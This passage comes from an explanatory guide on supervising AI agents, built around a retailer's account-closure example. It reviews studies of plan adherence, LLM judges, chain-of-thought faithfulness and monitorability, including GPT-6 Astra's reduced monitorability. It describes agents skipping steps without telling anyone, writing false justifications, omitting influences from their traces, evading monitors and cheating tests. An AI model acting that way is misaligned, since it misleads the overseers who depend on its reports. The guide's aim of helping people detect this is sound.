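Cocoa, a system for scientific research tasks, has a similar plan editor and lets either the person or the agent carry out each step. The retailer could assign the doubtful seasonal customers to the manager and the searching to the agent. According to Mozannar and colleagues, Cocoa doesn't allow new planning outside the planning phase, and its agent can't hand a step to the user during the run.

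Mozannar and colleagues expect joint planning to help in four ways. It can expose an ambiguous request, add knowledge the agent lacks, draw on the user's greater skill at planning in some fields, and let her watch the run less closely because she knows what should happen. As an example of added knowledge, they imagine a user who wants a Surface laptop charger. Her request is clear, but the agent plans to search Amazon, and she knows that only Microsoft's website officially sells the charger.

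These benefits are hypotheses. The study of Magentic-UI with real users was qualitative, so it can suggest how people use a plan editor but can't measure how much editing improves the results. On two sets of test tasks, Magentic-UI without a user did about as well as the fully autonomous system it was developed from, which suggests that adding interactive features did not weaken the agent.

Magentic-UI can also turn a completed run into a saved plan for next time. A language model writes the plan from the record of the run, including anything the user said. A correction about December customers could then still be in the plan the following October, although the manager would have to check that the model had included it and that it still applied.

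### What happened when people edited plans

A controlled experiment gives firmer but less encouraging evidence. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) analysed the work of 248 people recruited online, who used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, exchanging currency and planning a trip. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Half the participants could edit the plan and half had to accept it. Within each half, some checked every action and could correct it, while the others let the agent run by itself.

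Three of the six plans were correct, and the other three, for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, each had a flaw. After planning, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. Between 79 and 97 per cent of those who could not edit the flawed plans trusted them, depending on the task and group. Letting people edit did not make their trust more accurate overall, and made it less accurate for the alarm task, because some of them either distrusted a good plan or spoiled it and then trusted the result.

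Editing had mixed effects on the results as well. The table shows the percentage of participants whose task ended correctly:

| Who planned and who carried out the plan | All six tasks | Currency (flawed plan) | Alarm (correct plan) | Trip (correct plan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone in both stages | 54 | 0 | 95 | 6 |
| Agent planned, person checked the actions | 53 | 0 | 89 | 23 |
| Person edited the plan, agent ran alone | 47 | 10 | 75 | 3 |
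| Person took part in both stages | 56 | 13 | 82 | 22 |

The differences across all six tasks could be due to chance. In the currency task, the plan always failed unless participants edited it, and editing helped a few of them succeed. In the alarm task, editing made a correct plan worse. On average, edited plans were slightly worse than the originals. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times, which may partly explain this. In the trip task, the plan was good, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only people who checked its actions had a chance to correct that.

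Taking part in both stages also made the work more demanding, and He and colleagues report that it lowered people's confidence in their decisions. People with more experience with automatic assistants were, if anything, slightly worse at knowing when to trust the outcome.

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and a current model would probably write fewer flawed plans. People might still miss the remaining flaws, since they are less likely to expect one when most plans are good. A more important limit is that the participants were running errands for imaginary people. The agent had the same task description as they did, and it contained everything relevant, so participants could catch the agent's slips but had no knowledge of their own to add. The experiment gives the retailer's manager good reason to doubt that she will notice a flaw by reading a plausible plan, but it did not test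 whether she could improve the plan with what she knows about the Christmas trade.

### How much detail a plan needs

The currency plan was not detailed enough. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions into a single step, but the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so one transaction never happened. A reader might well consider the plan complete because it mentioned both.

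He and colleagues rated every plan for quality. When a plan left out a requirement or combined two actions in one step, the agent got the task right in only 1.8 per cent of cases. When the plan covered every requirement but some details were missing or wrong, it succeeded in 59 per cent, and with the best plans it succeeded in 66.7 per cent. The comparison is rough because the plans were for different tasks, but it suggests that giving every necessary action its own step matters more than getting every detail right.

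A more detailed plan takes more of the supervisor's time. The retailer's plan could name each account to close, but then the manager would have decided every closure herself. She would also have to guess at things the agent has not yet checked, such as how the database stores a returned order. Mozannar and colleagues explain that a plan written as a computer program could express conditions and repetitions exactly, but most users would find it hard to read. Magentic-UI therefore uses ordinary sentences, which are less flexible.

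For the account closures, steps 2 to 5 are worth specifying in detail because a mistake there reaches a customer or a colleague. The agent might interpret "take off seasonal customers" as people who bought Christmas decorations, and specifying "ordered in any of the last three Decembers" prevents that misreading. The agent can choose the wording of the search in step 1, since the manager can judge the result from the number of matches and the sample.

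### Whether agents follow the plans they receive

A good plan protects the December customers only if the agent carries it out. Programming agents usually have a plan in their standing instructions, but nothing forces them to follow it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix reported bugs in real software. Its standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and test the fix.

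They compared four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) under eight sets of instructions:

- the standard plan;
- no plan at all;
- the standard plan without the test that reproduces the fault;
- the standard plan without the final testing of the repair;
- the standard plan with the software's existing tests added at the beginning and end;
- the standard plan with a summary of the changes added at the end;
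- the standard plan with the repair moved ahead of the reproducing test;
- the standard plan, repeated every five steps as a reminder.

Liu and colleagues score a run by labeling each action with its phase and calculating three fractions. *Coverage* is the share of planned phases that occur at least once. For example, an agent that finds the code and changes it, but writes no tests, covers two of four phases and scores 0.5. *Order* is the share of planned phases in the longest sequence that begins in the right order. *Fidelity* is the number of planned phases divided by the sum of that number and the number of other kinds of phase the agent added. The overall score is the cube root of the three fractions' product, so a low value for any of them lowers it.

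The models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added others. DeepSeek-V3 added almost none but often skipped or reordered them. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproducing test on easy problems and to follow the plan more closely on hard ones. As a result, its failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, though the difference could be due to chance. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones.

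All four models repaired fewer faults without a plan, but Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini repaired only slightly fewer. They still went through much of the standard sequence, which they had presumably learned in training. An agent can therefore appear to follow a plan it has never seen, so the manager should test the plan as she would the agenda, by changing it and running the agent again.

#### Poor plans and reminders

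Leaving one phase out of the plan generally hurt performance more than removing the plan altogether. Omitting the final testing phase greatly reduced GPT-5 mini's performance but had little effect on DeepSeek-V3, which often skipped that phase anyway. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 are hard to interpret because, under some of the altered plans, it wrote hundreds of tool calls in a form the program couldn't run.

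An incomplete plan can be worse than none. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only that phase, seemingly because they treated the omission partly as an instruction to skip it. At the retailer, an agent that would have looked at order histories on its own might stop doing so once it receives a detailed plan that doesn't mention them.

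Adding sensible steps to the plan could also make results worse. Running the existing tests at the start hurt DeepSeek-V3, probably because their long output led it to work on setting up the test environment instead of on the fault. Adding a summary at the end made little difference for the three models that were working normally. When the plan put the repair before the test that reproduces the fault, Devstral-small mostly kept to its usual order.

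Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. It also made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely, while the other three followed it about as closely as before. This fits the earlier finding that restating a lost instruction reduced violations. The retailer can have a program show the agent the current plan again after each batch, at almost no cost.

Following the plan wasn't always best, however. Without a plan, each model repaired between 11 and 34 faults that it failed to repair with one. Most of these differences disappeared when Liu and colleagues allowed for random variation between runs, but between 4 and 16 per model remained. In the cases they inspected, the plan required a test that reproduced the fault, and the agent wrote an incorrect test and then kept changing the code to pass it. They conclude that developers should use adherence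 as a signal to investigate, not as a goal to maximise.

The study covers one kind of work and models weaker than today's best. Many of the faults may also have been in the models' training data. On a harder set of faults less likely to have been in that data, adherence was 13 per cent lower on average, though that comparison uses only 31 faults.

### Whether agents follow the plans they write

Liu's agents received a plan that people had written. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, also found large gaps between plan and action, even when agents wrote their own plans. They tested Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B on simulated household tasks, software repairs and two sets of web tasks. In one condition, the model wrote a plan and then worked as usual, choosing each action in response to the last result, with the plan in its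 context.

A program checked whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. On the household tasks, the repairs and one set of web tasks, 12 to 45 per cent of runs passed, depending on the model and the tasks. (The paper's summary gives 22 to 45 per cent, which leaves out Gemma's result on the repairs.) On the other web tasks, 42 to 68 per cent passed.

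Longer plans failed more often. On the household tasks, 37 to 50 per cent of runs passed when the plan had four or five steps, and 5 to 21 per cent when it had six or seven. Part of this decline follows from the rule that a single missing step fails the whole plan. If an agent has a 77 per cent chance of keeping to each step, it will complete about 31 per cent of plans with four or five steps, 18 per cent with six or seven, and 10 per cent with eight to ten. Qwen's actual results on the first set of web tasks were close to this, at 31.5, 17.9 and 8.6 per cent, so the rule alone could explain the decline there. On the household tasks, Qwen's results fell faster, so length seems to have had an effect of its own.

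Each extra step in a plan gives the agent another chance to leave something out, so the manager should not add steps she has no use for.

#### Letting a program enforce the plan

Oota and colleagues then had a program dispatch the steps, so that keeping to the plan's structure no longer depended on the model's attention. They compared four methods: following a fixed plan, revising the remaining steps after each result, dividing the task into smaller goals for separate workers, and trying several plans and keeping the best attempt. With DeepSeek-V4, success on the household tasks rose from 48 per cent when the plan was only text to 92 per cent with several plans. Trying several plans has the advantage of more than one attempt, but dividing the task into smaller goals, which doesn't rely on competing attempts, still reached 84 per cent.

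Enforcing a fixed plan helped much less. DeepSeek-V4 reached 56 per cent on the household tasks, and its success rate on the second set of web tasks fell from 47 to 37 per cent. A program that enforces every step makes the agent carry out even steps that no longer fit the situation. For the account closures, it would make sense to enforce the checkpoints in steps 4 and 5 and let the agent propose changes to the rest of the plan.

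A language model rated the plans for the household tasks, and its ratings had almost no relationship with whether the agent completed the task (the correlation never exceeded 0.18). When DeepSeek-V4 revised its plans as it went, they scored an average of 2.84 out of 3, and it completed 64 per cent of tasks. When it tried several plans, they averaged 2.53, but it completed 91 per cent. This result, and the fact that some participants trusted flawed plans, are reasons not to treat a well-written plan as proof of the work, although some developers do.

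### Scoring a skipped step and a revised one

Suppose the retailer's agent begins its six-step plan and finds that the live invoice system is down. It tells the manager, proposes using the finance department's export from the night before, and waits. She checks with the finance department before accepting, because the commitment to spare open invoices still applies however the plan changes. The agent then goes straight to the sample without removing the December customers, and doesn't tell her. The manager approves the sample without reading the order histories, and the agent completes the last two steps.

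| Step | What happened | Against the original plan | Against the revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the accounts | Done | Followed | Followed |
| 2. Check live invoices | Agent declared a change and used the export | Missing, with an unplanned step instead | Followed |
| 3. Take off December customers | Agent skipped it without telling anyone | Missing | Missing |
| 4. Show a sample | Done | Followed | Followed |
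| 5. Close the accounts | Done | Followed | Followed |
| 6. Test and report | Done | Followed | Followed |

Liu and colleagues' formulas don't allow for revisions, so they can lower an agent's score for a change that the agent declared and the manager accepted. Measured against the original plan, the agent carries out four of six steps in the right order and adds one of its own, so coverage and order are both 4/6, fidelity is 6/7 and the overall score is 0.72. If the accepted revision replaces the old second step, coverage and order rise to 5/6, fidelity to 1 and the overall score to 0.89.

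The revised score is the fairer measure of adherence, but it still doesn't show how much the skipped step matters. If the agent had completed step 3 but switched to the export without telling anyone, it would have scored 0.84, which ranks an undeclared but fairly harmless change as worse than the omission that closes 300 good customers' accounts. The strict check of Oota and colleagues fails both runs, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The manager learns more from the row marked "missing" than from either score. She also had a good chance to catch the omission at step 4, since a random sample of 50 from this list would contain about six December customers.

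An agent that can revise its plan to match whatever it does will always appear to follow it. In Oota's household tasks, agents that could rewrite the remaining steps after each result completed 100 per cent of their planned steps but succeeded in only 55 to 66 per cent of the tasks. The retailer should therefore keep the original plan, count the revisions and accept only those that the agent declared before acting on them. A change that the agent first mentions in its final report, or mentions only in the reasoning it writes for itself, still counts as a deviation.

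### How far to trust an automated judge

The account closures are easy to score because someone has already decided what happened at each step. In practice, a person or a program has to work this out from a long log, which is harder for some plans than for others. When two people labelled single programming actions by phase, they and Liu's program agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement). When two people judged whether whole household runs had preserved their declared plans, their kappa was only 0.35, and Oota's program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Judging a whole run is harder than labelling a single action, but the difference is smaller when the plan's steps leave a count or a list to check.

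For plans in ordinary language, developers increasingly use another language model as the judge. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by employees of the data company Snowflake, proposes a framework named after goals, plans and actions. *Goal fulfilment* measures whether the actions achieved the goal, *plan quality* whether the plan suited the goal, and *plan adherence* whether the actions matched the plan. Other measures cover the choice and use of tools, logical consistency and efficiency. A separate judge scores each measure.

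Scoring plan quality and plan adherence separately helps distinguish a specification failure, such as a plan that never mentions December customers, from a compliance failure, such as skipping step 3. Jia and colleagues count a replanned step as part of the plan when they judge adherence. The plan quality score covers whether the new step was a sensible response to the problem.

They tested the judges, built on Claude Sonnet 4, on 59 records of research agents in which experts had marked 281 errors. Together, the judges found 95 per cent of these, while a single general judge found about 55 per cent. The figure of 95 per cent doesn't describe the adherence judge, which had 65 errors of its own kind to find:

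| Result for the adherence judge | Value |
|---|---|
| Adherence errors it found | 89 per cent |
| Share of its flags that matched an adherence error | 52 per cent |
| Agreement with human scores on a three-level scale | 86 per cent |
| Consistency over five repeated runs (1 is perfect) | 0.83 |

Jia and colleagues attribute part of the low second figure to errors that the experts had missed. But the published accuracy figures are consistent with counting only the 281 marked errors. If that is how they were calculated, the extra flags were on real errors that people had put in other categories, and the table doesn't show how often the judge flags a correct step. The judges also had descriptions of these particular agents and examples from similar records, so a retailer could expect worse results until it had adapted the judges to its own work.

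The judge of plan quality was less reliable. It found 71 per cent of the relevant errors, although there were only 14, and its scores varied most between repeated runs. So the manager can use an adherence judge to flag the missing third step, as long as she checks the log herself before blaming the agent. She has more reason to rely on the finance department than on a second model for questions of plan quality, such as whether last night's export was an acceptable substitute for the live invoices.

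## Reading the agent's stated reasoning

When the retailer's agent skips the step that takes December customers off the list, the manager can see from the log that the step is missing but not why. The agent may have skipped it as unnecessary, or the instruction may no longer have been in its context. These faults need different corrections, so the manager has reason to read what the model wrote while working. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model writes it before an answer or a tool call, and developers train current models to reason at length this way.

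The manager hopes to learn which goal the agent is pursuing, what it has assumed and why it took or skipped a step. A line such as "the search already left out seasonal customers, so step 3 is redundant" would give her a reason for the skipped step and a false assumption to correct.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect such information in a trace. The first is necessity: in a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information passes through a fixed series of layers and can return to an earlier layer only as written text. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to go through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory. The second is propensity: models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Propensity is less dependable because training can change it. An agent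 can work out that ten months is longer than six without writing anything down, so for a single closure the manager can rely only on the agent's habit of writing out its reasoning.

She also may not see the trace itself. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the raw trace from a provider's summary of it and from the explanation an interface shows to users. A summary can remove hesitation and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the agent wrote "not sure these people have really left", the summary may leave that out.

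### Faithfulness and monitorability

A trace's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the action, while its monitorability is how well a reader can use it to predict or detect the behaviour that matters.

Suppose the trace contains the line about step 3 being redundant, but the agent actually decided to skip the step because of a note in the shared folder praising small databases. Without the note, it would have carried out the step. The trace is unfaithful about the cause, but anyone who reads it still learns that the agent is about to skip the December check and can stop it.

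A trace can also be faithful without alerting its reader to a problem. It might state that the agent is selecting everyone with no order in six months, and this might be exactly what determines the list. A manager who has never heard of the Christmas trade will see nothing wrong with that, but a colleague from sales would, so monitorability depends on the reader as well as the text.

To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something that could influence the model and check whether it appears in the trace. Testing monitorability requires a reader to judge cases with known correct answers.

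### Planting hints

The best-known test of faithfulness is an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes it and repeats it with twelve openly available models. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers again, with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a professor's supposed opinion.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the researchers count the hint as having influenced the model.
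4. They check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers influenced by a hint whose traces acknowledge that hint. In Anthropic's experiment, according to Young, it was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a long trace is not evidence of faithfulness.

Acknowledgment rates for Young's models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and had little to do with model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent this time. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more generous definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model explain the difference. The choice of judge also affects the rates. The table gives them for five kinds of hint, first with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and then with a method that accepts certain keywords and sends the remaining cases to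 three other models.

| The hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The large gap for expert opinion probably arises because the keyword method accepts any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the answer depended on him. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and which judge were used. The order in the Sonnet column is more useful to a supervisor. The models disclosed the influence of earlier answers and expert opinions least often, and both are common influences in a company. The retailer could add "head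 of sales thinks this customer has left" to some files in the copy of the database, see which choices change, and read the traces for those choices.

This test, like the one with ten customers, covers only what somebody thought to include. So an agent that reports every planted opinion may still leave out whatever led it to the six-month definition.

The final answer reveals even less than the trace. Using a rough keyword count, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap across 10,506 cases in which the hint influenced the model. Only the trace mentioned the hint in 55.4 per cent of them, and only the answer did in 0.5 per cent. A manager who reads only the agent's closing report will miss much of the information in the trace.

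### Measuring what a monitor can detect

Researchers call the reader of a trace a monitor, and in most experiments it is another language model. OpenAI has developed a set of tests that measure the monitor's success directly. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three kinds, which would look like this for the account closures:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the agent's input or surroundings and ask whether the monitor can find evidence of its influence. The retailer would add the note about small databases and see whether the monitor notices its effect.
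- **Process tests** ask whether the monitor can find evidence of a valid route to a correct result. For a correctly closed account, the trace should show that the agent looked at the order history.
- **Outcome-property tests** ask whether the monitor can detect a kind of behaviour that somebody has labelled independently. OpenAI's example is a programming task with no honest solution, in which the model may cheat to pass. The retailer's equivalent is a run in which the agent reports a check it never made.

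The researchers also compare monitors that see only the trace, only the actions, or everything. Without that comparison, they couldn't tell whether the trace contributed to a good result.

A monitor's score has to penalise false alarms as well as misses. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor flags by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 runs with a skipped step and clears 90 of 100 sound runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run catches all the skipped steps but scores 1 × 0 = 0.

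Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a check that takes fewer resources in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They had a language model rate each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Five models from 2025 scored between 95 and almost 100 per cent of the maximum on difficult questions.

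Emmons and colleagues scored only traces that led to correct answers, because they wanted to separate clarity from ability. These scores therefore leave out the wrong closures, which the retailer cares about most. The scores also describe how models write by default, and Emmons and colleagues say that developers still need separate tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

### Why one result cannot stand in for the other

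Li and colleagues ran two studies to show where a good result on one property does not mean progress on the other.

In the first, an open model, DeepSeek-14B, analysed code for security flaws. The researchers found an internal pattern associated with the part of the trace that identifies a flaw. When they suppressed it, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it suggests that the stated reasoning had some connection with the answer.

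They then gave the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer to a jury of three OpenAI models, which labelled each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury was right 42 per cent of the time, whereas answering "correct" every time would have been right 53 per cent of the time. When the researchers included analyses by two other models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. A human expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the researchers' labels, so missing information alone does not explain the jury's failure.

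The second study used an expert's supposed opinion as a hint. GPT-5.4, as the monitor, correctly separated influenced from uninfluenced answers in all 22 selected cases, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the trace added nothing. Most traces in the selected set mentioned the expert. The researchers could not check whether those mentions reflected the actual cause of the answers, because seven attempts to locate where the hint took effect inside the model failed.

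Both studies have small samples, and neither establishes that a trace was fully faithful or definitely unfaithful, but they do support the narrower claim that each property needs its own test. Li and colleagues want anyone making a claim about traces to list the links it depends on, from the model's computation to the trace, from the trace to the output, and from both to the monitor's verdict, and to mark each link as supported, unsupported or merely assumed. Under their scheme, one unsupported link rules out the claim.

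Suppose a vendor tells the retailer, "You can read why the agent closes each account," but has tested only whether a language model can spot bad closures from the trace. That test doesn't show that the trace gives the agent's actual reasons, or that the manager could use it to spot bad closures.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The high scores of 2025 did not guarantee that later models would be as easy to monitor. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It sometimes avoided detection when testers pushed it to do so.

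OpenAI adds that its evidence comes largely from tests of that kind, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the model's system card, in a passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, also reports decreases in monitorability in the company's standard evaluations, where the model is not told to hide anything. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial". A supervisor may therefore face fewer violations but be less likely to learn about them from the trace. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing a model beyond reading its reasoning.

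Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that new designs could weaken the necessity argument by letting models do more of their reasoning internally. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that this alarmed several safety experts, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard.

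If the trace reveals a bad plan, the manager has good reason to stop the run. The manager still needs to check the sample of 50 accounts when the trace looks harmless, because the agent may not have written down the reasoning that matters.

### What people get from a trace

A language model can read every trace the agent produces, but the manager reads only a few, between other tasks. Experiments with human readers suggest that she will find reading them harder than it looks.

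Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a reasoning trace influenced a later one. They removed one earlier sentence at a time, had the model rewrite the later sentence, and counted the removed sentence as influential if the later one's meaning changed. Eighty people then chose the influential sentence from four candidates, in 50 questions about simple arithmetic problems. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Neither taking longer nor experience with AI helped. In one example the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which most readers would skip as filler.

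This is a demanding test. A supervisor usually wants to know whether the agent considered something specific, such as the December orders, and doesn't need to know what each sentence depends on. But the result is evidence against assuming that each step in a trace leads to the next.

A supervisor also needs to notice mistakes. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one explanation of a model's moral judgment about a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound, and others had a planted flaw. Readers reported an error in 69 per cent of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66 per cent of those with invented details, but in only 39 per cent of those that left out an essential step. They also reported errors in 15.5 per cent of the sound ones.

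The retailer's mistake is an omission. Nothing in the agent's reasoning is false, but the agent never mentions the December orders. Omissions were also the most common flaw in the explanations that Park and colleagues collected from six models. Automated checkers were also poor at detecting them. Asking the checkers specifically about missing premises raised detection to 90 per cent, but they then wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

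Readers also found more of the flaws in cautiously worded explanations (50 per cent) than in confident ones (40.5 per cent), although they did not report trusting the confident ones more. People who missed a flaw trusted the system about as much as people who had read a sound explanation. Such explanations can therefore leave a supervisor's trust intact when it should fall. However, judgments about pictures are very different from database work, and the manager can look up a customer's orders, while these readers had no equivalent.

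A clearer layout might seem to be the remedy. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants and planted an error in some of the traces. The results for four of the formats were:

| Format | Preferred it overall | Located the planted error | Saw an error in a correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
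| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format was one of the worst for locating errors. Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the percentages rest on few answers. The traces were also only about four steps long, while the typical trace in Young's experiment ran from about 800 to 3,800 tokens, depending on the model. Plain reasoning may not do as well at that length. Even for longer traces, though, a format's popularity is poor evidence that it helps people check the reasoning.

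### Alternatives to the trace

A supervisor can ask whether the agent's action is justified instead of asking what went on inside the model. The agent then has to give a justification she can check against the records, and she can reject a bad closure without knowing what caused it.

The simplest version is a short justification that cites evidence for every claim, such as an order or an invoice. A supervisor can use it to check whether the cited records support the closure, but not to prove that the agent used them to decide. The agent may have chosen first and looked for support afterwards, and it may cite only the records that suit its choice.

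An argument with separate premises goes further, because the manager can challenge one premise and see what happens to the conclusion. Mirsky and colleagues recommend methods from argumentation theory, which supplies explicit rules for resolving conflicts between claims. Under one common rule, an argument stands if every argument that attacks it has itself been defeated. Take three arguments about a customer:

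- **A:** She has ordered nothing for ten months, so she has left and the agent should close her account.
- **B:** She has ordered every December for four years, so a ten-month gap is normal for her. (This attacks A.)
- **C:** She wrote last week that she is moving abroad and won't order again. (This attacks B.)

With only A and B, nothing attacks B, so the program accepts B and rejects A, and the account stays open. If C is added, it defeats B, and the program accepts A again. If the manager then finds that the letter came from a different customer, she removes C and the program accepts B again. She can follow each change without reading the model's reasoning.

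The program can work only with the arguments it receives, so if nobody enters B, nothing opposes A and the program correctly derives a bad closure. Mirsky and colleagues also point out that people can disagree about values as well as facts. Looking up more orders won't settle whether the company should keep a customer who costs more than she spends.

A record of assumptions lists what the agent has taken for granted, for example that a ten-month gap means a customer has left. The agent can write this list without guessing what the manager believes, which it would have to do to explain how their pictures of the task differ. But it can list only the assumptions it knows it is making.

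| Form | What it can reveal | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | A goal, doubt or shortcut that the final report leaves out | That the stated reason produced the action, or that nothing is missing |
| Justification tied to evidence | Whether the cited records support the action | That the agent relied on them, or that no other records matter |
| Argument with open premises | Which premise the decision depends on, and what follows if it is false | That anyone has raised every relevant objection |
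| Record of assumptions | What nobody has checked | That the list is complete |

The case for these alternatives rests mostly on reasoning about what people need. Whether they help supervisors catch more of an agent's mistakes is an open question, and the results of Lim and colleagues are a reason not to assume that they do.

The trace is still useful alongside these alternatives. An agent that closes accounts just to reach a high total may find decent evidence for each closure, and that goal might appear only in the trace. Korbak and colleagues warn that if users see the raw trace, developers may come under pressure to train it to look acceptable, which could make it less informative. An automated monitor could therefore read the traces while the manager reads justifications written for her.

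### One seasonal customer

Suppose the agent has skipped step 3, and one of the accounts in the manager's sample belongs to a woman who has ordered every December for four years. Asked to explain the closure, the agent might write:

> This customer has clearly disengaged. They have not ordered for ten months, well beyond the six-month threshold, and have no open invoices. Closing the account is consistent with the agreed criteria and will help keep the database accurate.

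The paragraph's tone is confident, and its details about the ten months and the missing invoice are true. But its claim that the closure meets the agreed criteria, which include the December check, is false. To spot the false claim, the manager has to remember the plan and notice what the paragraph doesn't mention. Readers in the experiment by Park and colleagues missed that kind of flaw more often than not.

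A structured justification for the same closure could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Close account 18207 | Agent |
| Reason | No order in the past six months | Agent |
| Order history | One order each December for the past four years | Database |
| Open invoices | None | Invoice system |
| December check (step 3) | No result on file | Program |
| Assumption | A ten-month gap means the customer has left. Not checked. | Agent |
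| What would reverse the decision | Evidence that she orders seasonally | Agent |

The omission now appears in the table as an assumption, and the order history a few lines below contradicts it. People notice contradictions more readily than gaps, so the manager should be more likely to catch this mistake, though this is an inference from a different kind of task.

The last column matters because an agent that filled in every field itself could write "December check: passed" as easily as it wrote the paragraph. The order history and the result of the check should therefore come directly from the systems that hold them. Someone also has to decide which fields the form contains. This form has a line for December only because the manager and the agent discussed seasonal customers when they made the plan.

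The manager can use the table to correct an assumption for more than one customer at a time. If she strikes out the assumption that a ten-month gap means a customer has left, a program can find every other account on the list whose closure depends on it and hold those closures until she has decided. She still can't tell from the table why the agent skipped step 3.

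## Following the work and deciding when to step in

A structured justification helps the manager only with the accounts she reviews. At 100 closures an hour, the run takes 24 hours, and she sees nothing wrong for most of it. She has to decide how much of the run to follow, and the agent needs a rule for when to call her. Psychologists who studied pilots and plant operators found long ago that following a dependable machine is harder than it seems.

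### Why watching reliable automation is hard

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the routine work and leave people to handle whatever the machine can't. But as *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument, the routine work gave people the experience they need to intervene. A manager who used to close accounts by hand would eventually have come across the December customers, but a successor who has only delegated the job may never have opened an order history.

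Attention also fades. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and to report the rare double steps. Within half an hour, they were missing more of the double steps. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it affects even willing and capable people because almost nothing happens while they watch.

People who only watch may also lose track of what is going on, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 by giving people a simulated expert system for navigation decisions and then taking it away. Those who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves.

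Two further effects concern trust. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) defines *automation complacency* as expecting a technology to work without knowing whether it will, and *automation bias* as relying on it without checking what it does. Raja Parasuraman and others showed in 1993 that constant reliability increases complacency. People in a flight simulation noticed far fewer failures of an automatic monitor when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Later work cited in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) attributes complacency to reduced attention, with people looking less often at whatever the machine is handling.

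### What experiments with coding agents have repeated

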